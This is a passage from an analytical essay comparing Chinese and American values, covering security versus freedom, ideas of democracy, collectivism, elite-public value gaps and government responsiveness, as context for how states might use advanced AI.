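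A person can give high ratings to both freedom and security, so the World Values Survey also asks which is more important. In wave 7, about 93 percent of Chinese respondents chose security, compared with about 28 percent of Americans. This is one of the largest differences between the two publics on any question. The list experiments on support for the government suggest a correction of at most 35 points. Subtracting that much from the Chinese figure here would still leave 58 percent choosing security.

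The question still shows only which value people rank higher, so a person who barely prefers security gets the same score as one who would give up every freedom for it. People may also be thinking of different dangers. An American might associate security with airport searches, while someone in China might think of crime, illness or a return to the poverty and upheaval their grandparents lived through. Democracy Digest reports the World Values Survey's explanation that people everywhere want free choice but put physical and economic security first while their survival is uncertain. On that view, the Chinese preference for security could weaken if people came to take their safety for granted.

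In another question, respondents choose between freedom and equality. This is useful because support for either one raises a person's score on the emancipative values index, so two people with the same score could choose differently.

People who prefer security also don't necessarily accept every kind of surveillance. The survey has separate questions about cameras in public places, monitoring of email and internet use, and gathering information about people without their knowledge. A person might welcome a camera outside the station but object strongly to an official reading their messages. Advanced AI makes this distinction more important because states could use it to read everyone's messages, which used to require an enormous number of officials.

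### What respondents mean by democracy

Most Chinese respondents describe their country as at least fairly democratic, although they can't vote the Communist Party out of power. Welzel explains answers like this by arguing that many people who say they want democracy, or that they already have it, don't mean liberal democracy.

To measure this, he uses questions on how far respondents regard various features as essential to democracy. Four are liberal: free elections, civil rights, equal rights and referendums. Four are not: the army stepping in to govern, religious authorities interpreting the laws, severe punishment of criminals, and a prosperous economy. He subtracts a person's average rating of the second group from their average rating of the first, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Writing *L* for the liberal average and *N* for the other, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the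 score is

(*L* − *N* + 1) / 2

Someone who gives all eight features the same rating, high or low, scores 0.5, which is a sensible precaution against people who agree with everything. Welzel then considers how strongly people want democracy and how critically they judge their own. A public that likes the word "democracy" but doesn't have a liberal idea of it, or doesn't judge its own government by that idea, puts little pressure on its rulers to hold free elections.

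This probably explains part of the Chinese result, but the list of non-liberal features is questionable. Consider two people:

- The first gives full support to all four liberal features. She also considers prosperity and severe punishment of criminals essential, but rejects military and religious rule. For her, *L* is 1 and *N* is 0.5.
- The second is lukewarm about elections and rights, and thinks that none of the other features has anything to do with democracy. For him, *L* is 0.5 and *N* is 0.

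Both respondents score 0.75, but the first strongly supports free elections and also expects a democratic government to get results, while the second might not care much if elections disappeared. A low score could mean that someone confuses democracy with military rule, or only that they expect democracy to make people better off.

Many Chinese respondents may also understand competitive elections but judge governments by something else. China has a long tradition of judging rulers by how well they look after the people. The title of Wenfang Tang's chapter in Zhong and Inglehart, "Democratic Authoritarianism", presents the combination as a distinct political outlook. Someone with this outlook could sincerely call an unelected government democratic because it seems to serve the public.

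Chinese respondents may also rate their country as democratic out of habit or fear. The Communist Party includes democracy in its official list of "core socialist values", so they have heard for years that China is a democracy, and some may consider it risky to disagree. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing Chinese respondents with different ideas of democracy. If the high ratings mainly reflect how people define democracy, respondents who consider free elections essential should rate China as much less democratic than their compatriots do. If they rate it just as highly, fear, habit or national pride becomes a more likely explanation.

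### Are Chinese people collectivists?

The common description of China as collectivist draws heavily on Hofstede's national scores for individualism, published in 1980. Those scores now look unreliable. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025) compared them with later measures in *Individualism–Collectivism* and found that they substantially overestimate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. According to Komisarof and Akaliyski's *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*, the company associated with Hofstede's framework revised its scores in 2023 because of similar concerns.

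Akaliyski and colleagues built a new index of individualism and collectivism for 102 countries and territories from nationally representative surveys. It treats individualism as a combination of freedom, tolerance of differences and equality between groups. This may not be what people interested in AI want to know about. Several of the questions listed in the *Online Supplementary Materials (SOM) for “Individualism-Collectivism”* concern religion: whether children should learn religious faith, how important religion is in life, and how often people attend services. The index counts religious answers as collectivist. Since few Chinese people are religious, these questions probably make China look more individualist, but they don't measure whether its people defer to the state or would make sacrifices for one another.

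"Collectivist" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

Chinese respondents are near the extreme in concern for their own group, as their low universalism scores show. Haslett and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, on which Chinese participants gave high ratings to statements about loyalty, such as that children should be taught to be loyal to their country. They adjusted for how high each person's ratings were in general, so the result shows what people rank highly, not that Chinese people care more than Americans overall. It also comes from a small online sample.

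Loyalty to family and loyalty to country can also conflict. An official who gives a contract to his cousin is loyal to his family at the public's expense. Someone who favours relatives over unknown compatriots may therefore be less willing than others to make sacrifices for the nation. The money-splitting task measures the first kind of loyalty and the loyalty statement above measures the second, so one can't simply add the two results together.

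**Support for redistribution.** Attitudes to competition and to income equality are only weakly related across countries, although people often assume that a collectivist public will want equal incomes and dislike competition. Respondents to the World Values Survey place themselves between the view that incomes should be more equal and the view that larger differences are needed as incentives, and separately say whether competition is good or harmful. In the supplementary materials, the correlation between liking competition and wanting larger income differences is only 0.11 across 97 countries, so a public's attitude to one explains about 1 percent of the variation in the other.

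A third question is whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for making sure that everyone is provided for. It differs from the other two because a person can want a safety net that keeps everyone out of poverty without minding how rich others become.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 is useful because it measures equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) separately from proportionality. China's constitution endorses the socialist principle "to each according to his work", which is a form of proportionality. A loyal supporter of the Chinese system could therefore think that a hard-working engineer deserves many times a lazy one's pay.

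**Deference to authority.** The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 measures authority, which covers respect for legitimate authorities and the defence of traditions, separately from loyalty. A soldier who refuses an order to fire on his compatriots may be highly loyal but not at all deferential. The strong Chinese preference for security over freedom and high expressed trust in the government both suggest more deference than in the United States. But trusting a government because it seems to be doing well is different from believing that people should obey whoever is in charge, since the trust would fall if the government began to fail, while the belief would persist.

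The label "collectivist" fits Chinese people reasonably well if it means partiality towards one's own group, and probably to some extent if it means deference. It fits their economic views least well. Deference is the most important of the three for predicting how a state would use AI, because it affects how much a government can do before people resist. But most of the surveys cited as evidence that China is collectivist don't measure deference.

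### Two ways to interpret the results

One interpretation is that moral progress depends on liberty, so the more emancipative public is the safer one to build on. Welzel claims that the change he describes in *Freedom Rising* increases happiness and helps redirect civilisation towards sustainable development. Another argument is that most moral reforms begin with a few people telling the majority that it is wrong. If advanced AI let a state easily find and silence such people, they might never get the chance to speak for those the state mistreats, including animals, foreigners and people not yet born.

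This argument can easily become circular, however, because the index counts acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality as points in favour. A rising score is therefore evidence of moral progress only for people who already share those views. A fairer test would use outcomes that people on both sides value, such as political freedom, but the index has a poor record of predicting where that will grow. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* identifies 37 countries whose values in 2013 implied that they should become more democratic. By 2020, seven had done so, 21 hadn't changed and nine had become less democratic. Across all 77 countries in the comparison, the index explained about 1 percent of the changes. Seven years is a short time for values to take effect, but the result gives little reason to expect a public's values alone to secure its freedom.

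The other interpretation is that liberal publics neglect collective welfare and so may resist limits on risky AI development. None of the twelve questions in the index is about what people owe to one another, so a person can get the highest score while opposing every tax and safety rule that would burden them.

Supporters of this view can't assume that individualists are selfish. Akaliyski and colleagues found that more individualist societies are no more selfish or competitive than others. Americans also divide money more evenly between friends and strangers than Chinese people do. Supporters could more defensibly argue that people in liberal societies may care about others but refuse to let the state compel them to act on that concern.

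People on both sides of this debate can cite Covid-19. By February 2022, according to Zhong and Inglehart, the disease had killed 921,984 people in the United States and 5,726 in China, though they call the Chinese figure questionable. That is roughly 280 deaths per 100,000 people in the United States and fewer than one in China. The Chinese government had imposed restrictions that most Americans would not have tolerated, and for two years they appear to have saved many lives. But it kept up its lockdowns, constant testing and mass surveillance long after most other countries had returned to nearly normal life. Then it lifted them suddenly, and many people died in the winter of 2022. A freer press and more open criticism might have led to an earlier and better-prepared exit. We can learn little from either period about what the Chinese public valued, because nobody asked it to choose the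 policy.

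## Whether elites share the values of their publics

China's leaders chose their Covid policies without asking the public, and a small number of people in each country will probably make the main decisions about advanced AI too. If their values differ from the public's, a survey of the public may be a poor guide to what the state will do.

Such a difference doesn't necessarily spoil the comparison between two countries, however. Let *P* be the average answer of a country's public, *E* the average answer of its elite, and *g* the gap between them (*E* − *P*). Then

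*E*<sub>US</sub> − *E*<sub>China</sub> = (*P*<sub>US</sub> − *P*<sub>China</sub>) + (*g*<sub>US</sub> − *g*<sub>China</sub>)

If both elites are more liberal than their publics by the same amount, the last term is zero, and the elites differ by as much as the publics do. Calculating that term requires averages for both elites and both publics on the same question. The U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published with partners in both countries in 2013, covered elites and the public on each side, but its questions were about security, such as how far the two countries could trust each other. On the values relevant here, researchers have mostly compared American elites with other Americans, or Chinese Communist Party members with other Chinese people, using different questions for each country.

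### Whom to count as elite

The narrowest definition of the elite includes only the few people who could give orders to a state's AI systems. National surveys contain too few of them to analyse, so researchers study larger groups, such as officials, party members, the rich or graduates of famous universities. The size of the gap between elite and public values depends on which group they choose.

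Between 2017 and 2019, researchers asked 599 people in leading positions in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States how much confidence they had in six international organisations, including the United Nations. The World Values Survey asked the public the same questions. On a scale from 0 to 3, the leaders averaged 1.8 and the public 1.4. The gap was 0.6 for senior bureaucrats and 0.2 for leaders of civil society groups. In Brazil the overall gap was 0.6, while in the Philippines the leaders had slightly less confidence than the public. The researchers filled quotas for each type of leader because nobody has a complete list to sample from, so these figures may not hold for elites in general.

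Confidence in the United Nations is partly a judgement about how well it works, but the same surveys also asked about abortion, homosexuality, divorce, sex before marriage, immigration and social order. The researchers used these answers to classify each person as liberal or traditional, then paired every leader with every member of the public from the same country. In about 22 percent of pairs only the leader was liberal, and in about 26 percent only the member of the public was, so leaders were about 4 percentage points less likely to be liberal. This gives no support to Hanson's guess that elites everywhere are closer than their publics to the rich Western trend, although an average over five countries could hide a different pattern in some of them.

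*Why Are Elites More Cosmopolitan than Masses?* (Strijbis, Teney and Helbling, 2019) found that elites were more favourable to open borders than the public. The two results are compatible, since someone can welcome trade and immigration but disapprove of divorce. It's less clear whether elites feel more attached to humanity as a whole. In the five-country surveys, leaders said they felt less close to the world than the public did (1.1 against 1.4, again on a scale from 0 to 3). But they also said they felt far less close to their own country (0.6 against 2.1). That is odd for senior officials and party leaders, so the surveys of leaders and of the public may not have recorded answers in the same way.

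### American elites and other Americans

Kertzer (2022) argues that people exaggerate the differences between elites and the public. He collected 26 studies that ran the same experiment on both groups. For example, researchers might tell only half of the participants that a military operation would be costly, and measure how much this lowers support for it. Elites and ordinary people reacted significantly differently in 39 of 162 such comparisons. Chance alone would produce about eight such differences, and after a correction for this, 19 remained (12 percent of the comparisons).

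Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed Kertzer's basic result but noticed that most of the experiments had changed few people's minds. Two groups that both ignore a message will look alike however much their values differ. Guntermann and Lenz therefore removed 23 unsuitable comparisons (placebos, for example), combined similar ones, and looked separately at the experiments that had an effect.

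| Comparisons included | Number | Elites and public reacted differently (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 12 |
| After removing and combining some | 90 | 23 |
| Only those with a significant effect on the public | 28 | 43 |
| Only those with a significant effect on elites | 30 | 63 |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the difference. An effect is more likely to be significant among elites if chance has inflated it in the elite sample, and the same chance error won't usually appear in the public's sample. Guntermann and Lenz also consider 28 and 30 comparisons too few for strong conclusions. Still, Kertzer's 12 percent is probably too low for messages that people respond to.

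Kertzer's other analysis is closer to the subject of values. It compares how 5,741 American foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public answered the same 1,504 foreign policy questions in polls between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After Kertzer adjusted for demographics, the yearly correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. He concludes that much of the gap reflects the elites' demographic characteristics, and that holding an elite position matters less. Guntermann and Lenz covered a wider range of topics and found a similarly high correlation (0.87) among people in the experiments who hadn't received any message, without adjusting for demographics.

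Suppose that 80 percent of graduates and 40 percent of other people support a treaty, whether or not they hold power. If 95 percent of the elite and 35 percent of the public are graduates, 78 percent of the elite and 54 percent of the public will support it. Adjusting for education, by comparing graduates only with graduates, removes the whole 24-point gap. Education explains the gap well, but 78 percent of the people who decide whether to sign the treaty still support it, so predicting what a state will do requires the unadjusted figure.

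A correlation can also be high when the gap between elites and the public is large. If elite support for every policy were exactly 20 percentage points higher than public support, the correlation would be 1.

Weakliem (2023) finds that American elites have long considered controlling and reducing illegal immigration a less important foreign policy goal than the public does, and that demographic differences explain only a small part of this gap. Elites also disagree with one another along party lines, so the size of the gap may depend on which party is in office.

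Fisman and colleagues (2015) used real money in *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*. They asked students at Yale Law School, many of whom will probably hold powerful positions, to divide money between themselves and an anonymous person, and compared them with a diverse sample of Americans. The cost of giving changed from round to round, which separates people who care about equality from people who care about the total. Suppose you have $30:

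- If it costs you $2 to give the other person $1, someone who wants equality will spend $20 so that both end up with $10. Someone who wants the largest total will keep everything.
- If it costs you $1 to give the other person $2, someone who wants equality will spend only $10, which leaves both with $20. Someone who wants the largest total (and doesn't mind who gets it) will give away all $30.

The Yale students were much more concerned with the total than other Americans were, and somewhat more selfish. Students whose choices favoured equality were more likely to go on to work for nonprofits. If people like the Yale students decide how to use advanced AI, they may be more willing than the public to accept a policy that makes the country much richer but leaves some people far behind.

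American politicians look more like the public in their attitudes to the use of power. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Bram found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. Strong ideologues, politicians in closely contested districts and people who felt threatened by their opponents were the most willing. Neither the politicians' answers nor the public's give much reason to hope that American leaders would refuse to use AI against domestic rivals.

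Even leaders who try to follow the public may misjudge what it wants. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, with 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 other Americans. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

### Communist Party members and other Chinese people

The Chinese Communist Party had about 80 million members in 2012, according to *Chinese Communist Party Members* (Tang 2012). That was about 6 percent of the population, so large national surveys include enough members to compare them with non-members.

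Ji and Jiang (2020), in *Enlightened One-Party Rule?*, used seven surveys with more than 80,000 respondents in total. They found that, compared with the average respondent, Chinese Communist Party members were more supportive of the equal treatment of men and women, checks on political power, and learning from foreign ideas. This was true whether or not the members worked for the government. The finding contradicts an assumption that Ji and Jiang expected many readers to make, that an authoritarian party attracts people with authoritarian views.

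About three quarters of the difference comes from selection, mostly by education. The Party recruits many graduates, and graduates in China tend to have more liberal views whether they join or not. Membership itself also seems to change views, but mainly among older and less educated members. *Is there a Political “Left” or “Right” in China?*, a summary of Pan and Xu's work by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, fits this explanation. It reports that richer, more educated and urban Chinese people are less nationalistic and more favourable to markets and democratic reforms.

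Party members have reasons to hide their opinions. They may praise gender equality because the Party officially favours it, but they would gain little by exaggerating their support for checks on power. Ji and Jiang tested whether dishonest answers could explain their result and concluded that they couldn't. Non-members are more likely to skip sensitive questions, though, so the surveys may describe them less accurately than Party members.

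These results suggest that Chinese and American elites could be more alike on liberty than their publics are, unless American elites also value liberty more than other Americans do, and by as much. If both states recruit their leaders mainly from urban graduates, the leaders would probably differ more on universalism than the publics do, because graduates and city dwellers are more universalist than their compatriots in the rich West but less so in the group of countries that includes China. In that case, the survey of the publics may overstate the difference between the leaders on liberty and understate it on universalism.

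Ordinary Party members have little power, and they may have joined more for their careers than for their beliefs. Dickson found in *Who Wants to Be a Communist?* that people who want a job in the bureaucracy or a state-owned company need to be members, though membership doesn't guarantee them one. Tang found two main factions among members in *Same Bed, Different Dreams*, so the average may not describe many of them. Ji and Jiang's surveys all predate 2020, so they can't show whether the Party has since changed the kind of person it recruits.

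### Students at China's leading universities

Some of China's future leaders and AI developers now study at Tsinghua University and Peking University. In April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 1,028 students there through student-only online forums. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports the answers alongside earlier polls of other Chinese people and of Americans.

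| Statement (shortened) | Students who agreed (%) | Other Chinese respondents (%) | Americans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80 | 78 | 35 |
| Pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35 | 33 | 51 |
| The government should regulate AI | 85 | no figure | 70 |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17 | no figure | 44 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | no figure | 67 |

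The comparison polls date from 2022 and 2023, and their wording differed. The Chinese figure for a pause, for example, combines the 27 percent who wanted to pause only systems more powerful than GPT-4 with the 6 percent who wanted to pause all research on large models.

On both questions with a Chinese comparison, the students were within about 2 points of other Chinese respondents and much further from Americans. This is some evidence that the educated elite shares the wider public's optimism about AI. But the Chinese comparison on whether AI does more good than harm comes from an online poll by Ipsos, whose Chinese samples are more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The similarity may therefore be partly because both groups are educated.

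Optimism about AI is also mostly a belief about what AI will do, so the students' ranking of the risks that worried them is better evidence of their values. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, and the welfare of AI systems came last. The ranking can't show whether the students thought AI welfare unimportant or only less urgent than the other risks, but it gives no sign that China's elite is especially ready to include AI systems in its moral circle. The students' concern about surveillance suggests that they value privacy more than one might expect, given the overwhelming Chinese preference for security over freedom.

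The students received 3 to 20 yuan for taking part and had to give their WeChat IDs to get the money, which may have discouraged frank answers. Corvino and Li thought this mattered most for two questions, on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States. About 61 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without such cooperation, which is the answer the Chinese government would prefer.

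These answers are now two and a half years old. AI systems have become far more capable since April 2024, so students might now be much more worried about extinction, or more excited about what AI can do. The survey is better evidence of how similar the students were to other Chinese people at the time than of what they think today.

### Substitutes for asking the leaders

No survey reaches the top leaders of either country, but some reach fairly senior Chinese officials. The Government of Canada's *Changing ideological influence in China* describes a survey of 1,300 officials in Anhui province, including 1,067 Party members, mostly at the levels of director and director-general. Those levels are several ranks below the national leadership. Officials also don't always answer honestly. Researchers who surveyed officials at provincial Party schools found that political pressure moved their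 answers to sensitive questions closer to the Party's values.

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence of top leaders' values, and speeches are the easiest to get. A leader who keeps mentioning future generations when nobody requires it may care about them, but speechwriters choose many of the words, and the leader also has to please colleagues, voters or foreign governments.

Career records show what a leader studied, where they worked and who promoted them. They are harder to fake than a speech, but they rarely reveal motives. An official who spent ten years in a poor province may have wanted to help the people there, or may have had no better offer. Two officials with almost identical careers can also disagree about how their state should use AI.

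Political psychologists also try to measure leaders' beliefs by coding their statements. In one common method, they count how often a leader describes other political actors as cooperative or hostile, and subtract the hostile share from the cooperative share. A leader with 60 cooperative descriptions and 40 hostile ones scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because coders apply the same rules, scores are easier to compare than impressions. But the method can't correct for a leader who talks about peace while preparing for war, and translation may change how hostile a verb sounds. The score also measures how a leader sees other states, which doesn't tell us whether the leader cares about people born in 2200.

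### Upbringing and selection

With so little direct evidence, people tend to rely on general arguments. One is that leaders grow up in the same culture as everyone else. They learn what is right from the same kinds of parents, teachers and stories, usually long before they have any power. A Chinese leader should therefore put family and compatriots first, much as other Chinese people do, and an American leader should share the usual American attitude to free speech.

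This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who grow up in the same country still differ widely in universalism and moral expansiveness. Suppose two countries each chose seven leaders at random from their publics. If the publics differed by about one standard deviation, the estimated gap in universalism between China and the United States, the higher-scoring country's leaders would have the higher average about 97 percent of the time. If the publics differed by 0.41 standard deviations, which is more typical of moral expansiveness, this would fall to 78 percent. If one randomly chosen person made all the decisions in each country, the figures would be about 76 and 61 percent.

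But no country chooses its leaders at random. People who reach the top usually want power badly and have spent decades defeating others who wanted it too. A Chinese official has to win the approval of superiors for every promotion, an American politician has to raise money and win elections, and the founder of an AI company has to persuade investors to risk billions. These contests may reward people who care less than average about strangers, or who care more about winning than about what happens in a hundred years.

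Even a weak correlation between ambition and values could make elites' values differ greatly from the public's. Suppose a country chooses as its leaders only the most ambitious person in every million. If ambition follows a bell curve, these people are on average about 5 standard deviations more ambitious than the public. If the correlation between ambition and universalism is −0.2, they will be about one standard deviation less universalist (5 × 0.2). That is as large as the estimated gap between the Chinese and American publics, even though ambition would explain only 4 percent of the variation in universalism among individuals.

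If selection works the same way in both countries, both groups of leaders will shift by the same amount and the gap between them will remain. The gap would disappear if the correlation were −0.3 in the United States and −0.1 in China, and it would double if the correlation were −0.1 in the United States and −0.3 in China. Real selection is less extreme than in this example, because luck, family connections and being in the right place also affect who reaches the top.

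Most of the evidence on selection comes from people far below the few who might control a state's most advanced AI. Chinese Party members are more liberal than the public largely because of whom the Party recruits, so selection doesn't always favour worse values (at least by liberal standards). The American politicians in Bram's study were about as willing as the public to entrench their party's power. The argument from upbringing seems reasonable for groups this large, but selection is much more severe for those at the top. Nobody has measured how ambition and universalism are related among candidates for those top positions in China or the United States.

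## How far governments act on what their publics value

Leaders who don't share their public's values may still act on them if they would otherwise lose votes or face unrest. People who call a government responsive may be making any of three claims.

- **Match.** Policy agrees with what most people want.
- **Movement.** Policy changes because opinion changes.
- **Regime.** Over decades, what people value shapes the kind of political system they live under.

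A government's policies can match its public's values even if the public has no influence over them, as when a dictator happens to like what his subjects like. Policy can also respond to the public without matching what it wants, as when a parliament raises spending whenever voters ask for more but always spends half of what they want. And a public with little say over any particular law may still matter a great deal if it determines whether the country holds elections at all.

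Inferring AI policy from surveys of public values depends mostly on evidence that policy changes when public opinion changes. Most of the research measures whether policy matches opinion, and a match can end as soon as leaders and the public disagree.

### The dispute about American policy

Earlier studies found that American federal policy agreed with the majority about two thirds of the time. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) asked whether this was because politicians followed the majority or because the majority usually agreed with people who had more influence. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the government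 had made the change within four years.

| Whose preferences | Effect when considered alone | Effect alongside the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each number is the estimated rise in the chance of adoption between the lowest and the highest support in the data, so 0.03 means 3 percentage points. With the other two groups' views held at neutral, a proposal had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whatever average citizens thought of it. The chance was 18 percent if one in five affluent citizens favoured it and 45 percent if four in five did. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans get what they want mainly when richer people or organised groups want it too.

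Affluent and average citizens wanted nearly the same things, with a raw correlation of 0.94 between their preferences across the proposals. Gilens and Page attributed part of this correlation to survey error that affects both groups, and their correction lowered it to 0.78. Even then, the two groups' preferences are so similar that it is hard to tell from a regression which group's matter. Many journalists nonetheless took the study's results to mean that the United States is an oligarchy.

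Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which he had set the true influence of average citizens. When he set it at about 0.4, more than half the figure for the affluent, the method's estimate was still essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. Gilens disputes the simulation in a published response.

In a simpler count, Bashir also found that average citizens got the outcome they preferred in 47 percent of the 185 cases where they and the affluent were on opposite sides. This contradicts the popular summary that the rich almost always win. It is weaker evidence that average citizens have influence, because they were defending existing policy more often than the affluent were, and existing policy usually survives in the American system. They could have won many of those cases without influencing the government's decision.

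Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, objects to another method, which Gilens used in earlier work. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 points. Enns argues that this produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. An invented example with four proposals shows how.

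| Proposal | Support among the rich (%) | Support among the poor (%) | Chance of adoption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 45 |

The poor support policies A and B more than the rich do, and the rich support C and D more than the poor do. From A to B, support rises by 40 points in both groups, and the chance of adoption rises by 10 points. The same is true from C to D, so within each pair, policy follows the two groups equally. Across all four policies, as support among the rich rises from 20 to 80 percent, the chance of adoption tends to rise (15, 35, 25 and 45 percent). As support among the poor rises over the same range, the chances are 35, 15, 45 and 25 percent, and the best-fitting line through them is flat. An analyst would conclude from this line that the poor have no influence.

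The example works only because C and D have better chances than A and B to begin with. To the statistician Andrew Gelman, that looks like a form of advantage for the rich. He put this to Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?* (2026) and doubted that the political conclusion had changed much, since he had always read the claim that rich people rule as a relative one. Enns replied with real cases, including one from 1981, when 24 percent of the affluent and 12 percent of the poor favoured supplying military weapons to China. Support was higher among the affluent, but three quarters of them did not support the idea, so they would hardly have gained from its adoption. Something else, such as business lobbying, may explain why such proposals do better.

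Both sides agree that we can't learn anything about the very rich from these data. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in California might earn together, while the founders of AI companies are thousands of times richer.

Whether policy follows the public as a whole matters more for comparing countries. Enns reanalysed the same 1,779 proposals and found that public opinion predicted adoption about as well as interest groups did. He estimates that, with interest groups at the midpoint of their scale, the chance of adoption rises from about 12 percent for the least popular proposal to about 71 percent for the most popular. He acknowledges that his model may not be the true one. Politicians may also have wanted the popular proposals anyway.

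The link between public opinion and policy is looser over the range where most real disagreements fall. In Gilens and Page's data, bare majorities got the policy change they favoured about 30 percent of the time, and majorities of 80 percent got it 43 percent of the time. If that pattern reflected the public's influence and held in two countries, a gap of nearly 30 points in public support for a policy would change its chance of adoption by about 13 points.

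### Europe

Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, did a similar study of about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries from 1978 to 2017. They score each group by the share of its members whose preference matched what the government did, rather than deciding whether the group as a whole won. If 60 percent of a group favours a change, the group scores 60 if the government makes the change within five years and 40 if it doesn't.

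The poorest fifth scored 53.7 on average, the middle three fifths 55.1 and the richest fifth 57.1. The gap is small but appears in almost every country and year. Persson and Sundell expected it to be larger where incomes are more unequal, campaign finance is less regulated, unions are weaker or turnout is lower, but they found no evidence for any of these explanations. The result also depends somewhat on the measure. When they counted how often policy agreed with the majority of each group, the middle had the highest rate, at 51 percent, compared with 48 percent for the rich and 40 percent for the poor.

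Other studies of democracies tentatively support the same conclusion. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, 2021) found that policy in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden matched the preferences of affluent citizens much better, though it followed Gilens's approach and so is open to Enns's objection. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a review of 1,163 estimates from 25 studies, found that on the whole policy reflects the preferences of the rich better, but that results vary a lot with the statistical model and with party politics. Party matters in the United States too. In Grossmann's *Which groups win policy under each party?*, the political scientist Agustin Markarian discusses research in which different groups get the policies they want under Democrats and Republicans.

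A score of 55, barely better than chance, probably understates how well these governments match their publics' views. Pollsters ask about current controversies and rarely about policies that almost everyone supports, such as keeping hospitals open. But AI policy is a current controversy, so the low figure may be the relevant one.

### Do leaders change course when opinion does?

None of these studies can show that opinion caused the policy. Researchers measured opinion first, which helps, but politicians often campaign for a policy long before they enact it, and may have created the support themselves.

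An experiment avoids this problem by varying what leaders believe about the public. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a hypothetical crisis, and told some that the public supported military action and others that it didn't. Members were more willing to use force when told that the public supported it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied public opinion. In separate experiments, Israeli and American citizens chose between parties or candidates. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic policy did, so voters can also influence decisions about force by choosing who makes them.

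This is some of the best evidence that politicians respond to public opinion, and military force is one of the areas where a state's use of AI matters most. However, the crisis was imaginary, and the members knew exactly what the public thought. In a real crisis over AI, the public might have no settled view for weeks, and officials might keep the facts secret. Israeli voters also think about war more than most voters do, which probably makes their representatives unusually attentive to public opinion on it.

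### What Chinese county governments respond to

Chinese officials don't face competitive elections, but they do respond to pressure. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted requests on the websites of 2,103 county governments, 73 percent of all counties. Each post came from a supposed resident who wanted help in obtaining the Minimum Livelihood Guarantee, a cash payment for people whose income falls below a level that the local government sets. The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions:

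1. the request alone;
2. the request with a vague threat of collective action;
3. the request with a threat to complain to a higher level of government;
4. the request from someone who claimed to be a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

They looked for replies after 10 and 20 working days, and counted anything that wasn't automatic, including a request for more details.

About a third of counties replied to the plain request. Threatening collective action and threatening to appeal to officials' superiors each raised the reply rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, which is roughly a third more replies. Claiming Party loyalty made no detectable difference. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly, while the threat to appeal to their superiors did not.

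Ordinary people can get local officials' attention in an authoritarian state, and they are more likely to get it by threatening trouble than by professing loyalty. The experiment doesn't show that the Chinese state follows its public's values, mostly because of its design. The resident asked the county to carry out a national policy, not to change it. Chen and colleagues chose a personal request partly for ethical and practical reasons, and they measured whether officials provided information, not whether anyone would have received the money.

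The threats also wouldn't change national aims. A county official fears a complaint to the province because the province can end his career, but the leadership in Beijing has no superior. It can't watch more than 2,000 counties, so it benefits when citizens report lazy officials. Local responsiveness can therefore strengthen central control. Hinting at a protest over a late benefit is also very different from trying to organise people across provinces against a national policy. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead people to act together.

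The political scientist Rory Truex found a similar boundary in the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Members made proposals that reflected their constituents' wishes on many everyday matters but avoided political reform, a pattern he calls "representation within bounds". National AI strategy seems likely to fall outside those bounds, although complaints about a badly run AI system at a local benefits office might fall within them.

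How often city governments answer letters is a poor measure of democracy. *Street-Level Responsiveness of City Governments in China, Germany, and the United States* (2021) reports parallel experiments in which researchers asked the mayor's office in over 6,000 cities how to start a business. Chinese and German cities answered 36 to 37 percent of the requests, and American cities answered 22 percent. American and German cities favoured citizens over foreigners, while Chinese cities did not. Ranking the three states by response rate would put the United States last and China level with Germany, even though the German public has more influence over national policy than the Chinese public does.

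### Do values decide the kind of regime?

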